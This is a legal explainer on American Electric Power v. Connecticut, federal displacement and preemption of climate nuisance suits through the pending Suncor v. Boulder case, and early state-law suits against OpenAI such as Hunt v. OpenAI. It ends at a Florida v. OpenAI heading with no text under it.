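# American Electric Power v. Connecticut (2011) and lawsuits over AI catastrophes

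## The displacement doctrine and the 2011 decision

In *American Electric Power Company, Inc. v. Connecticut* (*AEP*, 2011), the US Supreme Court stopped plaintiffs from using judge-made federal law to limit greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies over their part in global warming. All eight justices who took part agreed that the Clean Air Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates air pollution, meant that federal judges could not set their own limits. They did not decide whether the plaintiffs could sue under state law instead.

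That open question matters for artificial intelligence because people who say that an AI system harmed them mostly sue its developer under state law. A developer here is a company that trains and releases general-purpose AI models. To end such a suit using federal law, a developer needs a different and harder argument than the one that won in 2011.

### Torts, displacement and preemption

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the injured person can sue. Public nuisance is the tort of unreasonably interfering with a right that the general public shares, such as clean air or safety. A plaintiff may ask for damages, which are money for harm done, or for abatement, which is a court order to end or reduce the nuisance. Most American tort law is state law, and judges made much of it case by case. The exception is federal common law, the rules that federal judges make without a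 statute in the few areas of special federal concern.

Congress can end either sort of claim. A federal common-law claim is displaced when Congress legislates on the question. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, including state tort law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) gives the usual classification. Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states may add nothing. Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could obey both laws, or when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. These types can overlap, since a statute with an express preemption clause may still preempt other state law by implication.

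Congress can also write a savings clause, which preserves other law, such as state tort claims. How much the clause preserves depends heavily on its exact words, according to a Duke University guide to preemption (2022).

### From copper smelters to Lake Michigan

The line of cases behind *AEP* begins with *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907). Georgia asked the Supreme Court to stop two copper companies in Tennessee, close to the state line, from emitting sulphurous fumes that were destroying forests, orchards and crops in five Georgia counties. The companies had stopped roasting ore in open heaps and built tall chimneys, but by Georgia's account these only carried the gas farther. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that although Georgia owned very little of the damaged land, it was a "quasi-sovereign" with an interest in all the earth and air within its borders, so the suit was not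 an ordinary dispute between neighbours. Georgia had also given up the option of stopping the fumes by force when it joined the Union, and could sue in the Supreme Court instead. Holmes therefore gave less weight than usual to what an injunction would cost the companies. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result but objected to giving states special treatment. In his view, Georgia won because it had proved its case, as a private landowner might.

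Nine years later, in *State of Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1916), the Supreme Court set emissions limits itself. Its decree prohibited one of the companies from letting more than 45% of the sulphur in its ore escape. It also capped the total at 25 tons a day from April 10 to October 1 and at 50 tons a day for the rest of the year. The company had to keep daily records and report them monthly under oath, and the Court appointed an inspector. The *AEP* plaintiffs wanted a judge to set emissions caps, as the Supreme Court had done in this case.

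Holmes had not explained whether he was applying state or federal law. The distinction mattered less then, because federal judges drew on a "general" common law of their own, under a doctrine dating to *Swift v. Tyson* (1842). The Federal Judicial Center notes in *Erie Railroad Company v. Tompkins* that many corporate litigants preferred this body of law to state laws that could be hostile to outside businesses.

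The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Tompkins, a Pennsylvanian, was walking beside a railway line at night when something like a door projecting from a passing freight train struck him. The railroad argued that under Pennsylvania decisions he was a trespasser and it owed him almost nothing. But Tompkins had sued in a federal court in New York, which applied general law rather than Pennsylvania's, and a jury awarded him $30,000. Justice Louis Brandeis objected that a person's rights now depended on whether a state or federal court heard the case. His best example was a Kentucky taxi company that had reincorporated in Tennessee so that a federal court would enforce a contract that was void under Kentucky law. "There is no federal general common law," Brandeis wrote, and unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress governs the matter, a federal judge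 must apply state law.

A narrower federal common law survived. On the day it decided *Erie*, the Court held in another opinion by Brandeis that the sharing of an interstate stream was a matter of federal common law, on which no single state's law could be conclusive. It applied federal common law to pollution in *Illinois v. City of Milwaukee* (1972) (*Milwaukee I*). Illinois alleged that the Milwaukee area alone was putting some 200 million gallons of raw or poorly treated sewage into Lake Michigan every day. A unanimous Court held that federal common law covers "air and water in their ambient or interstate aspects", and cited *Tennessee Copper* as the leading case on air. Because four states border the lake, the dispute called for one federal rule. Several federal water statutes already existed, but the Court did not think their remedies had to be the only ones. Justice William O. Douglas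 warned in the opinion that new federal laws and regulations might in time replace this common law.

Illinois filed its claim in a federal trial court in May 1972. Five months later, Congress rewrote the federal water pollution law, now known as the Clean Water Act, and made it illegal to discharge pollutants without a permit. The lawsuit continued, and after a six-month trial in 1977 the judge found a nuisance and imposed requirements much stricter than those in Milwaukee's permits. A state court enforcing the permits had given the city until 1993 to finish the construction that would control one class of sewer overflow, but the federal judge required the city to eliminate those overflows by 1989.

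### Why displacement is easier than preemption

In *City of Milwaukee v. Illinois* (1981), or *Milwaukee II*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the new statute had displaced the claim recognised nine years earlier. Justice William Rehnquist described federal common law as a stopgap that courts use only because Congress has not dealt with a problem that needs a federal answer, so the reason for using it ends once Congress does. The test is whether the statute "spoke directly" to the question, a phrase from *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Higginbotham* (1978), in which the Court refused to add damages for "loss of society" to those Congress allowed for deaths at sea.

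In preemption cases, by contrast, judges presume that the historic powers of the states stand unless Congress had a "clear and manifest purpose" to override them. Rehnquist reasoned that this presumption protects the states when federal and state power conflict, while displacement concerns only which branch of the federal government makes federal law. Because the states are represented in Congress but not in the federal courts, respect for the states is, if anything, a reason to prefer federal statutes to federal common law.

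The Supreme Court relied heavily on how comprehensive the 1972 legislation was, but said in a footnote that this would not have been relevant had the claim rested on state law. State law does not depend on a gap in the federal statutes. A large federal regulatory scheme can therefore displace a federal nuisance claim without, by itself, defeating a state one.

A savings clause can likewise preserve some law without saving federal common law from displacement. Illinois pointed to a provision that let states adopt stricter pollution limits, and to another under which nothing "in this section" restricted rights under any statute or common law. Rehnquist read the first as protecting limits that come from state law, perhaps including state nuisance law applied to polluters inside the state. It didn't help Illinois, because a limit that a federal judge sets under federal common law is a federal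 limit. He read the second literally, to mean that the section on citizen suits did not extinguish other remedies, which left open whether the rest of the Act did.

Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, complained of "automatic displacement". He thought that judge-made rules could work alongside a statute and help carry out its policies, above all in disputes between one state and the citizens of another. In his view, the majority had turned nine years of litigation into a "meaningless charade". Rehnquist answered that nothing was automatic, because a court must still examine the scope of the legislation and ask whether it deals with the problem the common law used to govern. The history of the case supports him to a degree, since the water statutes that existed before 1972 touched the same subject but had not displaced the common law.

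Illinois had argued that both federal and state nuisance law applied. In another footnote in *Milwaukee II*, Rehnquist called that inconsistent, because "if federal common law exists, it is because state law cannot be used." Oil companies have since relied on that sentence in climate cases. It did not decide anything about state law in 1981, since the Supreme Court said in the same opinion that whether a state claim was available was not before it.

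### How carbon dioxide came under the Clean Air Act

The displacement test could bar a climate suit only if the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, and for some years the EPA denied that it did. In 1999, a group of private organisations petitioned the agency to regulate emissions of four greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide, from new motor vehicles. The EPA refused, and Massachusetts and others went to court. They won in the Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

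The vote was 5–4. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision* observes that most of the majority opinion concerned standing, or whether Massachusetts had suffered the kind of injury that entitles a party to sue. The Supreme Court had less trouble with the statute itself. It held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's "capacious definition" of an air pollutant, so the EPA had authority to regulate them. Environmental groups had wanted this ruling, but it also meant that Congress had legislated on carbon dioxide, which put a federal nuisance suit over the same gas at risk of being displaced.

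### The lawsuit against the power companies

Eight states and New York City filed that suit in July 2004. The states were California, Connecticut, Iowa, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont and Wisconsin, though New Jersey and Wisconsin later withdrew. Three nonprofit land trusts, the Audubon Society of New Hampshire, the Open Space Institute and the related Open Space Conservancy, filed a separate complaint against the same defendants. The states and the city alleged risks to public land, infrastructure and health, while the trusts feared for the habitats of rare species on their land.

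The defendants were American Electric Power, Southern Company, Xcel Energy, Cinergy and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation. Together they ran fossil-fuel plants in twenty states. According to the complaints, they were the five largest emitters of carbon dioxide in the country, and their 650 million tons a year made up a quarter of the US power sector's emissions, a tenth of all US emissions from human activity, and 2.5% of the world's. Standing was so contentious partly because even shutting down all of these plants would have left almost all global emissions in place.

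Both groups claimed that the emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law or, failing that, a tort under state law. They sought abatement rather than damages, asking the court to cap each defendant's carbon dioxide emissions and then lower the cap by a set percentage every year for at least a decade.

In 2005 Judge Loretta Preska, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed both suits under the political question doctrine. The doctrine bars courts from deciding disputes that they could resolve only by first making a policy choice that belongs to the elected branches. She saw the question of how far to cut emissions, and at whose expense, as such a choice.

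In 2009, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed on every point. It treated the case as an ordinary, though large, tort suit and held that the plaintiffs had standing and had stated a valid claim under the line of cases that included *Milwaukee I*. It also held that the Clean Air Act had not displaced that claim, because the EPA had not yet set any greenhouse gas limits for the defendants' plants. The judges declined to speculate about whether future rules would address the plaintiffs' complaint.

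### The Court's reasoning

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that federal common law covers some interstate pollution, but warned that federal judges should not make the law on every subject suited to federal law. She did not decide whether these plaintiffs would have had a claim without the Clean Air Act, because the Act would have displaced any such claim.

She then applied the test from *Milwaukee II* and asked whether the statute "speaks directly" to carbon dioxide from the defendants' plants. The test doesn't require evidence that Congress meant to abolish nuisance suits. *Massachusetts* had already established that the gas was a pollutant under the Act, and section 111 covers the plants as stationary sources of pollution. Under that section, the EPA lists categories of sources that, in its judgement, contribute significantly to air pollution that may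 endanger public health or welfare. For each listed category, the agency must set performance standards for new and modified plants and regulate existing ones. If it sets no limit for a pollutant or source, states and private parties can petition for a rule, and a federal court can review the agency's response.

The plaintiffs wanted limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, and the Clean Air Act already provided a way to seek them. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Court, therefore saw no room for "a parallel track" under federal common law.

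The plaintiffs' best argument was that no federal limit on existing plants' emissions was yet in force in June 2011. The EPA had only promised, in a settlement that March, to issue a final rule by May 2012. The Clean Water Act, the statute at issue in *Milwaukee II*, had banned every discharge without a permit, whereas under the Clean Air Act a plant could emit carbon dioxide freely until the EPA set a limit. On this view, displacement in *AEP* would bar federal common-law suits over emissions that were not yet regulated.

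Ginsburg rejected the distinction. She reasoned that Congress chooses different methods for different problems and could hardly forbid every unlicensed release of carbon dioxide, which people exhale. The test under *Milwaukee II* was whether Congress had occupied the field, not whether it had done so "in a particular manner". Here Congress had occupied the field by delegating to the EPA the decision whether and how to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. That delegation included the power to set no limit, so even if the EPA finished its rulemaking and declined to regulate, federal judges could not use nuisance law to impose the limits it had rejected.

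The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued on the day of the ruling that precedent plainly dictated this result, because displacement follows from what Congress did, however slow or lenient the agency turns out to be. That seems right as a reading of *Milwaukee II*, although the facts of that 1981 case were easier because Milwaukee's sewers were already under permits and a state court order. In *AEP*, the statutory power alone was enough for displacement, before the agency had used it against the defendants.

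The agency must base its judgement on the criteria in the statute, and a court can set aside a refusal to regulate that is arbitrary or contrary to law. Plaintiffs who disliked the coming rule could seek review in a federal court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Massachusetts* had shown that this route could succeed, but more than seven years passed between the petition and the ruling, and the ruling itself imposed no limit on anyone. A reviewing court decides whether the agency acted lawfully. It does not set emission limits itself, which the Supreme Court had done for the copper company in 1916.

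Ginsburg thought it sensible, as well as binding, for the agency to decide first and judges afterwards. Setting a limit for one industry means weighing the environmental gain against energy needs and economic disruption. The EPA can commission scientific studies, convene experts, invite public comments and consult state regulators. A trial judge has only the evidence the parties put in the record, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. Yet the plaintiffs wanted individual judges to decide how much carbon dioxide was "unreasonable" and what cuts were feasible, and their lawyers had estimated at argument that similar suits could follow against "thousands or hundreds or tens" of other large emitters. Rehnquist had made much the same point in 1981, citing the Milwaukee trial judge's admission that some of the expert testimony went over everybody's head.

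The reach of this comparison is debatable. The Volokh Conspiracy suggested that it might make courts hesitate over state-law climate claims too, since a judge applying state nuisance law has no more scientific help than one applying federal law, and different states may reach different answers. But Ginsburg offered the comparison as a further reason to respect Congress's choice to give the decision to an agency. Where Congress has made no such choice, there is no expert regulator to prefer to the judge. And if the claim arises under state tort law, *Milwaukee II* requires a court to look for a clear congressional purpose to override that law, and the limits of a judge's expertise don't show that Congress had one.

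### What the justices left undecided

The Court split 4–4 on jurisdiction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor took no part because she had sat on the case in the Second Circuit. Four justices would have held that at least some of the plaintiffs had standing under *Massachusetts* and that no other threshold obstacle, such as the political question doctrine, barred the suit; the other four would have held that no plaintiff had standing. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place for the parties but sets no precedent, so the Supreme Court could go on to displacement without settling who may sue over global warming.

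Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote separately that he accepted the displacement analysis only on the assumption that the Court had interpreted the Clean Air Act correctly in *Massachusetts*. No party had asked the Court to reconsider that interpretation, but the result depended heavily on it. If the Act did not cover greenhouse gases, Congress would not have spoken to the question, and the Court would have had to decide whether federal common law offered a claim.

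The state-law claims also survived the ruling. The Second Circuit had never reached them, because it thought that federal common law governed the dispute. Ginsburg wrote that once federal common law was displaced, the availability of a state suit would depend in part on whether the Clean Air Act preempted it. The parties had not briefed that issue, so the Supreme Court sent it back to the lower courts. Fifteen years passed before the justices heard argument on state-law climate claims themselves, in *Suncor v. Boulder County*.

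## State-law climate suits after the decision, 2012 to 2026

The plaintiffs in *AEP* had asked for caps on emissions, so others could still argue that federal common law allowed suits for money. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Native Village of Kivalina v. ExxonMobil Corp.* (2012). Kivalina is a village of about 400 people on a thin strip of land in north-western Alaska. Sea ice used to shield its shore from winter storms, but as the ice shrank, the storms began to erode the land. The village sued ExxonMobil and other oil, coal and power companies for the cost of moving, which government estimates put at $95 million to $400 million.

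Lawyers for the Alaskan village of Kivalina argued that damages would not set an emissions limit and so would not interfere with the EPA's work. The Ninth Circuit held that displacement removes the claim itself, so a court cannot award damages for it. The judges relied on a 1981 Supreme Court ruling against fishermen who sought compensation for sewage dumped at sea.

In a concurrence in *Kivalina*, Judge Philip Pro wrote that once federal common law is gone, state nuisance law becomes available to the extent that federal law does not preempt it. Later plaintiffs relied on state law. According to Suncor and Exxon Mobil's *Brief for Petitioners* (2026), governments had first sued mainly car makers and power companies under federal law, then sued fossil-fuel producers for damages under state law in state courts. The producers tried to move the cases to federal court. The city and county of Boulder,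 Colorado, sued in April 2018, and the parties spent five years disputing only whether the case belonged in state or federal court before it went ahead in a Colorado court.

### The law of the polluting state

Both sides in these cases rely on *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987), which Justice Ginsburg cited in *AEP* when she left the state-law claims open. Landowners on the Vermont shore of Lake Champlain had sued a paper mill on the New York side under Vermont nuisance law. By then the Clean Water Act had displaced the federal common law of water pollution. The Supreme Court considered whether the Act also preempted state law, starting from the usual presumption against preemption.

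The Act's savings clauses ruled out field preemption, but Vermont law was still preempted because it conflicted with the Act. If downstream states could apply their own laws, a mill with a valid permit could face a different standard from each of them, and a Vermont court could make it change equipment and timetables that regulators had approved. New York nuisance law did not create this problem, because the Act allowed the state where a discharge occurs to be stricter than the federal government. The landowners could therefore sue, even in a Vermont court, but only under New York law. The Court excluded Vermont law by a 5–4 vote, and the four dissenters would have allowed the claims under either state's law.

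Two federal appeals courts later applied the same reasoning to the Clean Air Act. In *Bell v. Cheswick Generating Station* (2013), the Third Circuit let Pennsylvanians sue a nearby coal plant over ash and odours under Pennsylvania law. In *Merrick v. Diageo Americas Supply, Inc.* (2015), the Sixth Circuit allowed a Kentucky suit over whiskey vapour that fed a black fungus on neighbouring houses. In both cases the plaintiffs lived in the same state as the polluter.

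Climate plaintiffs value *Ouellette* because state law survived displacement even though no provision of the Clean Water Act expressly authorised nuisance suits. Oil companies value it because the injured state's law could not be applied to a polluter in another state, and most climate plaintiffs want courts to apply the law of the place where they were harmed. Choosing which state's law applies is harder for carbon dioxide, because the gases that warm Colorado come from everywhere, while the landowners on Lake Champlain sued over one mill in one state.

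### The two-step argument

New York City sued five oil companies in 2018 under New York nuisance and trespass law, seeking the cost of protecting itself from rising seas and heat. The companies made what this report calls the two-step argument. The first step is that some harms cross state lines to such an extent that only federal common law can govern them. The second is that if a statute has displaced that law, no claim remains. The Second Circuit accepted the argument in *City of New York v. Chevron Corp.* (2021).

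At the first step, the judges decided that the dispute needed a single federal rule, even though the city had brought its claims under state law. The city was suing over the effects of emissions around the world, and a large enough damages award would press the companies to change their conduct everywhere. At the second step, the judges held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal claim for domestic emissions, as *AEP* and *Kivalina* required. The Act does not cover foreign emissions, but the judges declined to create a federal claim over those because of the risk to foreign policy.

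The city replied that state law must then be available again. The Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that Congress had replaced one federal rule with another, which did not give state law authority over a subject it could not govern before. This reasoning reverses the ordinary presumption against preemption, because a state-law claim can proceed only if the statute permits it. The Clean Air Act permits only suits under the law of the state where the pollution originates.

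Other federal appeals courts sent climate cases back to state courts in the same years, but those rulings did not reject the two-step argument. A defendant can generally move a case to federal court only if the plaintiff's own claim arises under federal law, and a federal defence isn't enough. New York City had filed its suit in federal court, so the Second Circuit could consider the defence.

Maryland's Supreme Court accepted the argument in 2026 when it ruled against Baltimore, whose suit also dated from 2018. It also found the claims inadequate under Maryland tort law. According to Legal Newsline, the court found no "duty to warn the entire human race of the effects of climate change", and Justice Matthew Fader wrote in a concurrence that "tort law is not up to the task." The US Supreme Court does not review a state court's reading of state tort law, so Baltimore could still lose even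 if the justices reject the two-step argument.

### The reply from Hawaii and Colorado

Hawaii's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco LP* (2023). It held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal common law of interstate pollution, which therefore could no longer preempt anything. The court found that the Act itself did not preempt Honolulu's claims either, because they concerned deceptive marketing. The companies could sell "as much fossil fuel as they wish" without further liability if they stopped misleading the public. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in January 2025. Winters (2025), in *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Challenge to Climate Tort Suits*, predicted that the issue would return, given how much the defendants stood to lose.

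The issue returned in a case from Colorado, Boulder's suit against Suncor and Exxon Mobil. Boulder's claims include public and private nuisance, trespass and unjust enrichment. They rest on the theories that the companies misled the public for decades about climate change, and that they produced and sold fossil fuels at levels they knew would alter the climate. The second theory is harder to separate from emissions than anything in the Honolulu case, because under it a company would have to sell less fuel or pay damages.

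Colorado's Supreme Court let both theories proceed in May 2025, by five votes to two. The majority found no authority for the idea that defunct federal common law still excludes state law. It also doubted that federal common law had ever covered such claims, because Boulder is not a state, is not suing an emitter and does not ask a court to stop any pollution. Justice Carlos Samour, in dissent, thought the claims closely resembled those that federal common law used to preclude. In his view, the question was whether the Clean Air Act affirmatively authorises them, and he found that it does not.

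The two sides disagree about why state law gave way to the federal rule. If states never had power over interstate pollution, the end of that rule gives them none, but if state law merely yielded while the rule was in force, it can now apply again. The companies rely on Rehnquist's footnote in *Milwaukee II*, which treated federal common law and state law as mutually exclusive. The plaintiffs, Boulder County and the City of Boulder, read the footnote in their *Brief for Respondents* as describing what happens while a judge-made rule is in force.

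State law had some role in cross-border nuisance disputes before *Tennessee Copper*, which supports the case for state-law climate suits. In 1844 a New Hampshire court applied New Hampshire law to flooding caused by a dam in Maine, and in 1852 the US Supreme Court looked to Pennsylvania law when a canal company diverted water in New Jersey and harmed a mill across the river. But each dispute involved one structure and an identifiable neighbour, so the cases are weaker evidence about emissions that mix in the atmosphere.

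### Suncor v. Boulder County

In August 2025, Suncor and Exxon Mobil asked the US Supreme Court to review the Colorado ruling. The federal government filed an uninvited brief supporting them, which Harvard Law School (2025) described as unusual and as a change from the government's earlier position. In the Honolulu case, the government had told the justices that they would have to "fashion a new body of federal common law" to cover such claims.

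On February 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026). The companies asked whether federal law bars state-law suits over harm that plaintiffs attribute to climate change, when the greenhouse gases behind it crossed state and national borders. The justices added the question of whether they have jurisdiction under the relevant statute and under Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes over concrete injuries.

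The companies' main argument is that, under the structure of the Constitution, states are equal sovereigns and none may regulate conduct outside its borders. Emissions from every state and country mix in the air, so a Colorado judgment over their effects would in practice govern fuel sales in Texas and Norway. When the states joined the Union, they gave up the means independent countries use to settle such disputes, and for over a century federal courts supplied federal rules instead. The companies argue that the Clean Air Act "did not invite state law to apply in this area for the first time." They accept that Congress could authorise state claims, but say it must do so clearly.

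Boulder finds that concession hard to reconcile with the theory. If a Colorado claim violates the equal sovereignty of Texas, it is not obvious how Congress could cure the violation by allowing the claim. Boulder's best argument is that *Ouellette* and *AEP* have already settled how to decide whether state claims survive. In both cases a statute had displaced federal common law, and the Court treated the survival of state claims as a question about what the statute preempts. Boulder also relies on *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988), in which Congress had repealed federal controls on petrol prices. The Court remarked that the repeal left no "pre-emptive grin without a statutory cat" and refused to presume that the states were still excluded from regulating them.

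Boulder seems right that the ordinary preemption tests apply. *Ouellette* applied the presumption against preemption, which would make little sense if the Constitution had already excluded state law. The companies can point to its statement that the only state suits that remain are those "specifically preserved by the Act", but the Court used the ordinary preemption tests to decide what the Act preserved. The result in *Ouellette* is less helpful to Boulder, because it excluded the law of the injured state. Boulder can answer, first, that it is suing over marketing and production, which need no emissions permit, and second, that the question before the justices is whether any state's law can apply, and the Colorado courts can decide which state's. If Boulder wins only on the second ground, it might have to prove its case under the laws of many different states.

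A Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2026 also supports Boulder. Winston Hencely, a former soldier injured by a suicide bomber at a US base in Afghanistan, sued the military contractor that had employed the attacker. E&E News, in *Oil industry's Supreme Court win spills into climate lawsuits*, reported that the justices voted six to three to let the suit proceed. Justice Thomas wrote that "no provision of the Constitution and no federal statute" justified preempting the state's ordinary authority over torts. The decision also shows that a strong federal interest, here the conduct of a war, does not by itself defeat a state claim.

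The Department of Justice makes a separate argument in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2026). It rejects what it calls a "butterfly-effect theory of state authority" and argues that a state may apply its law to conduct elsewhere only if the effects inside the state are direct enough to treat the defendant as present there. It compares Boulder's suit to Oregon penalising cruise lines around the world for spreading a pandemic that strains Oregon's hospitals. Boulder answers that this turns proximate cause, which tort plaintiffs must already prove, into a constitutional rule. It adds that states routinely apply their law to defective cars, asbestos and internet fraud that originate elsewhere.

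The government and the companies also invoke foreign affairs. The Department of Justice argues that the United States has opposed liability and compensation schemes in international climate negotiations, and that dozens of local suits undercut that position. Boulder replies that a diplomatic preference lacks the force of law, and that its opponents have identified no statute, self-executing treaty or executive agreement that its claims contradict.

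The companies and the government also argue that the Clean Air Act itself preempts the claims. They contend that the Act gives control of emissions to the EPA and the source states, and that fifty sets of juries would undermine that arrangement. Boulder answers that the Act regulates those who emit pollution, not those who advertise or extract fuel. In *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Montana* (1981), the Supreme Court quickly rejected the claim that the Act preempted a state tax on coal, although such a tax can reduce coal use. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), it allowed state claims over the deceptive marketing of "light" cigarettes even though a federal statute expressly limited state regulation of cigarette advertising. These precedents support the deception theory more strongly than the sales and production theory. But under both theories Boulder's injuries come from emissions, which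 a jury would have to trace through the atmosphere.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

While the case was pending, the EPA weakened the argument based on the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the agency had found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In February 2026 it repealed the finding and concluded that the Act does not authorize it to set vehicle standards to address climate change. It has not yet extended that reasoning to power plants and other stationary sources.

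Boulder asks how the Clean Air Act can preempt suits about emissions that the government says it cannot regulate. Ginsburg's reasoning in *AEP* depends on Congress having delegated the decision whether to regulate, so it covers an agency that declines to use its authority but not one that has none.

The companies and the government respond in footnotes that the Constitution bars Boulder's claims regardless of the EPA's authority. This response protects the first step of the two-step argument but puts the second at risk. If the Act does not cover greenhouse gases, it may not have displaced federal common law, and a plaintiff could argue that the federal nuisance claim has returned. The companies would then have to show either that federal common law offers no such claim, which *AEP* left undecided, or that the harm has no remedy under the Constitution until Congress provides one.

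For now the repeal does not undo *AEP*, because that case concerned power plants, which fall under a different section of the Act from vehicles. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, also remains a precedent. Courts are reviewing the repeal, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If they uphold the new reading and it is extended to stationary sources such as power plants, *AEP*'s basis for displacement would disappear.

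### Jurisdiction, the argument and the possible outcomes

The justices may never decide these questions. Federal law lets the Supreme Court review only final judgments of state courts, and the Colorado court had only refused to dismiss the case before trial. Suncor and Exxon Mobil say they had started a separate proceeding in Colorado's highest court, which ended when that court ruled. They rely on *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. Christian* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court treated a Montana proceeding of that type as a separate lawsuit. Boulder replies that the Montana proceeding sought an order against the trial judge, whereas the companies asked for an ordinary early appeal and named Boulder as their opponent.

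The parties also dispute whether the companies have suffered the injury that Article III requires for Supreme Court review. The companies say that the ruling injured them by exposing them to liability and further legal costs. Boulder answers that any liability remains speculative until it proves its case, and that the cost of defending a lawsuit is not a sufficient injury.

Justice Alito heard neither argument. The Court's clerk announced in a letter on September 28, 2026 that he would not continue to take part. He had withdrawn from earlier oil cases because of his shareholdings. He later called his recusal from this case "prudent", although the Court's lawyers had advised him that it was not required. Eight justices heard the case on October 5.

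Reporters made no clear prediction after the argument. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, wrote that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. Thakore and Kim (2026), in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, described tough questions about the future of Boulder's suit, and Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the result was open. A justice who rejects the constitutional arguments can still find that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims. The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25-170* showed no decision as of November 26, 2026, and the Court normally finishes its term by early the following July.

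If the Court dismisses the case for lack of jurisdiction, the Colorado ruling stands and Boulder's suit returns to the trial court. The companies could raise preemption again after a final judgment, perhaps years later. In the meantime, Colorado and Hawaii would still allow claims that Maryland and the Second Circuit reject. A 4–4 tie on the merits would also leave the Colorado ruling in place without setting a precedent.

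A ruling for Boulder would let the state suits continue, though the plaintiffs would still have to prove causation and overcome other defences. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, put the number of similar claims at more than two dozen, while the companies count nearly 60 governments that have sued. The justices could also allow only some of the claims. For example, they could allow those about deception and bar those about production, or follow *Ouellette* and allow only claims under the law of the state where the pollution originates.

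The companies could win on the ground that the Clean Air Act preempts the claims, a ruling that would mostly concern air pollution. They could instead win on the ground that the Constitution itself bars the claims. Because that ruling would not depend on a statute, defendants could try to extend it to other harms that cross state lines, including harms from AI systems. Groups outside the energy industry have filed briefs, including CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, and the Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence. Congress could also settle the climate question itself, and a bill to give the fossil-fuel companies immunity was pending when Boulder filed its brief in July 2026.

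## AI lawsuits and the scholarship on AI liability, 2024 to 2026

Suits against AI developers also rest mostly on state tort law, and many of the early ones concern a death or injury linked to a chatbot. Two resemble *AEP* more closely, because the plaintiffs ask a court to end a public nuisance by restricting what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may do. A Hawaii resident filed the first in 2025, and the state of Florida filed the second in 2026.

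### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate representing himself, sued OpenAI in the federal trial court in Hawaii in May 2025. He asked for an injunction keeping the company's products out of the state until it could show it had comprehensive safety measures. His five claims, all under state law, were public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. The case was in federal court only because the parties came from different states, and federal judges have applied state law in such cases since *Erie*.

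Hunt explained the nuisance claim in an essay for Scientific American, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He argued that OpenAI was unreasonably interfering with public rights in Hawaii by releasing ever more capable systems without adequate safeguards. The harms he feared included lost professional jobs, disruption to tourism, misuse of Hawaiian cultural knowledge and damage to democratic processes. OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's summary of the motion, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

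In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* for lack of standing, without reaching that argument. Hunt's complaint described things that AI "could" or "may" do, which the judge found too speculative. The harms would also affect him no differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. He also had not explained how an injunction against OpenAI would solve the problem when other companies could keep offering comparable systems in the state.

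Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to answer the last objection. In that case, the Supreme Court let a state challenge the EPA's inaction even though new rules might do little to slow global warming. The judge replied that Congress had authorised that type of challenge, which relaxed the usual standing requirements, and that no statute gave Hunt a similar right. But in *AEP*, four justices would have found standing under *Massachusetts* for a nuisance suit that no statute had authorised. Their view set no precedent, and it would help a state more than a private citizen because *Massachusetts* relied partly on a state's special position as a sovereign.

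The order does not mention displacement or preemption. OpenAI had also invoked the political question doctrine, the ground on which the trial judge dismissed *AEP* in 2005, but the Hawaii court did not decide that issue. It allowed Hunt to amend every claim except the one based on the public trust, a doctrine that binds only the state government. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an injunction, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). In the latest reported step in the case, OpenAI opposed the request in mid-October 2025 on much the same grounds as before (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

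### Florida v. OpenAI

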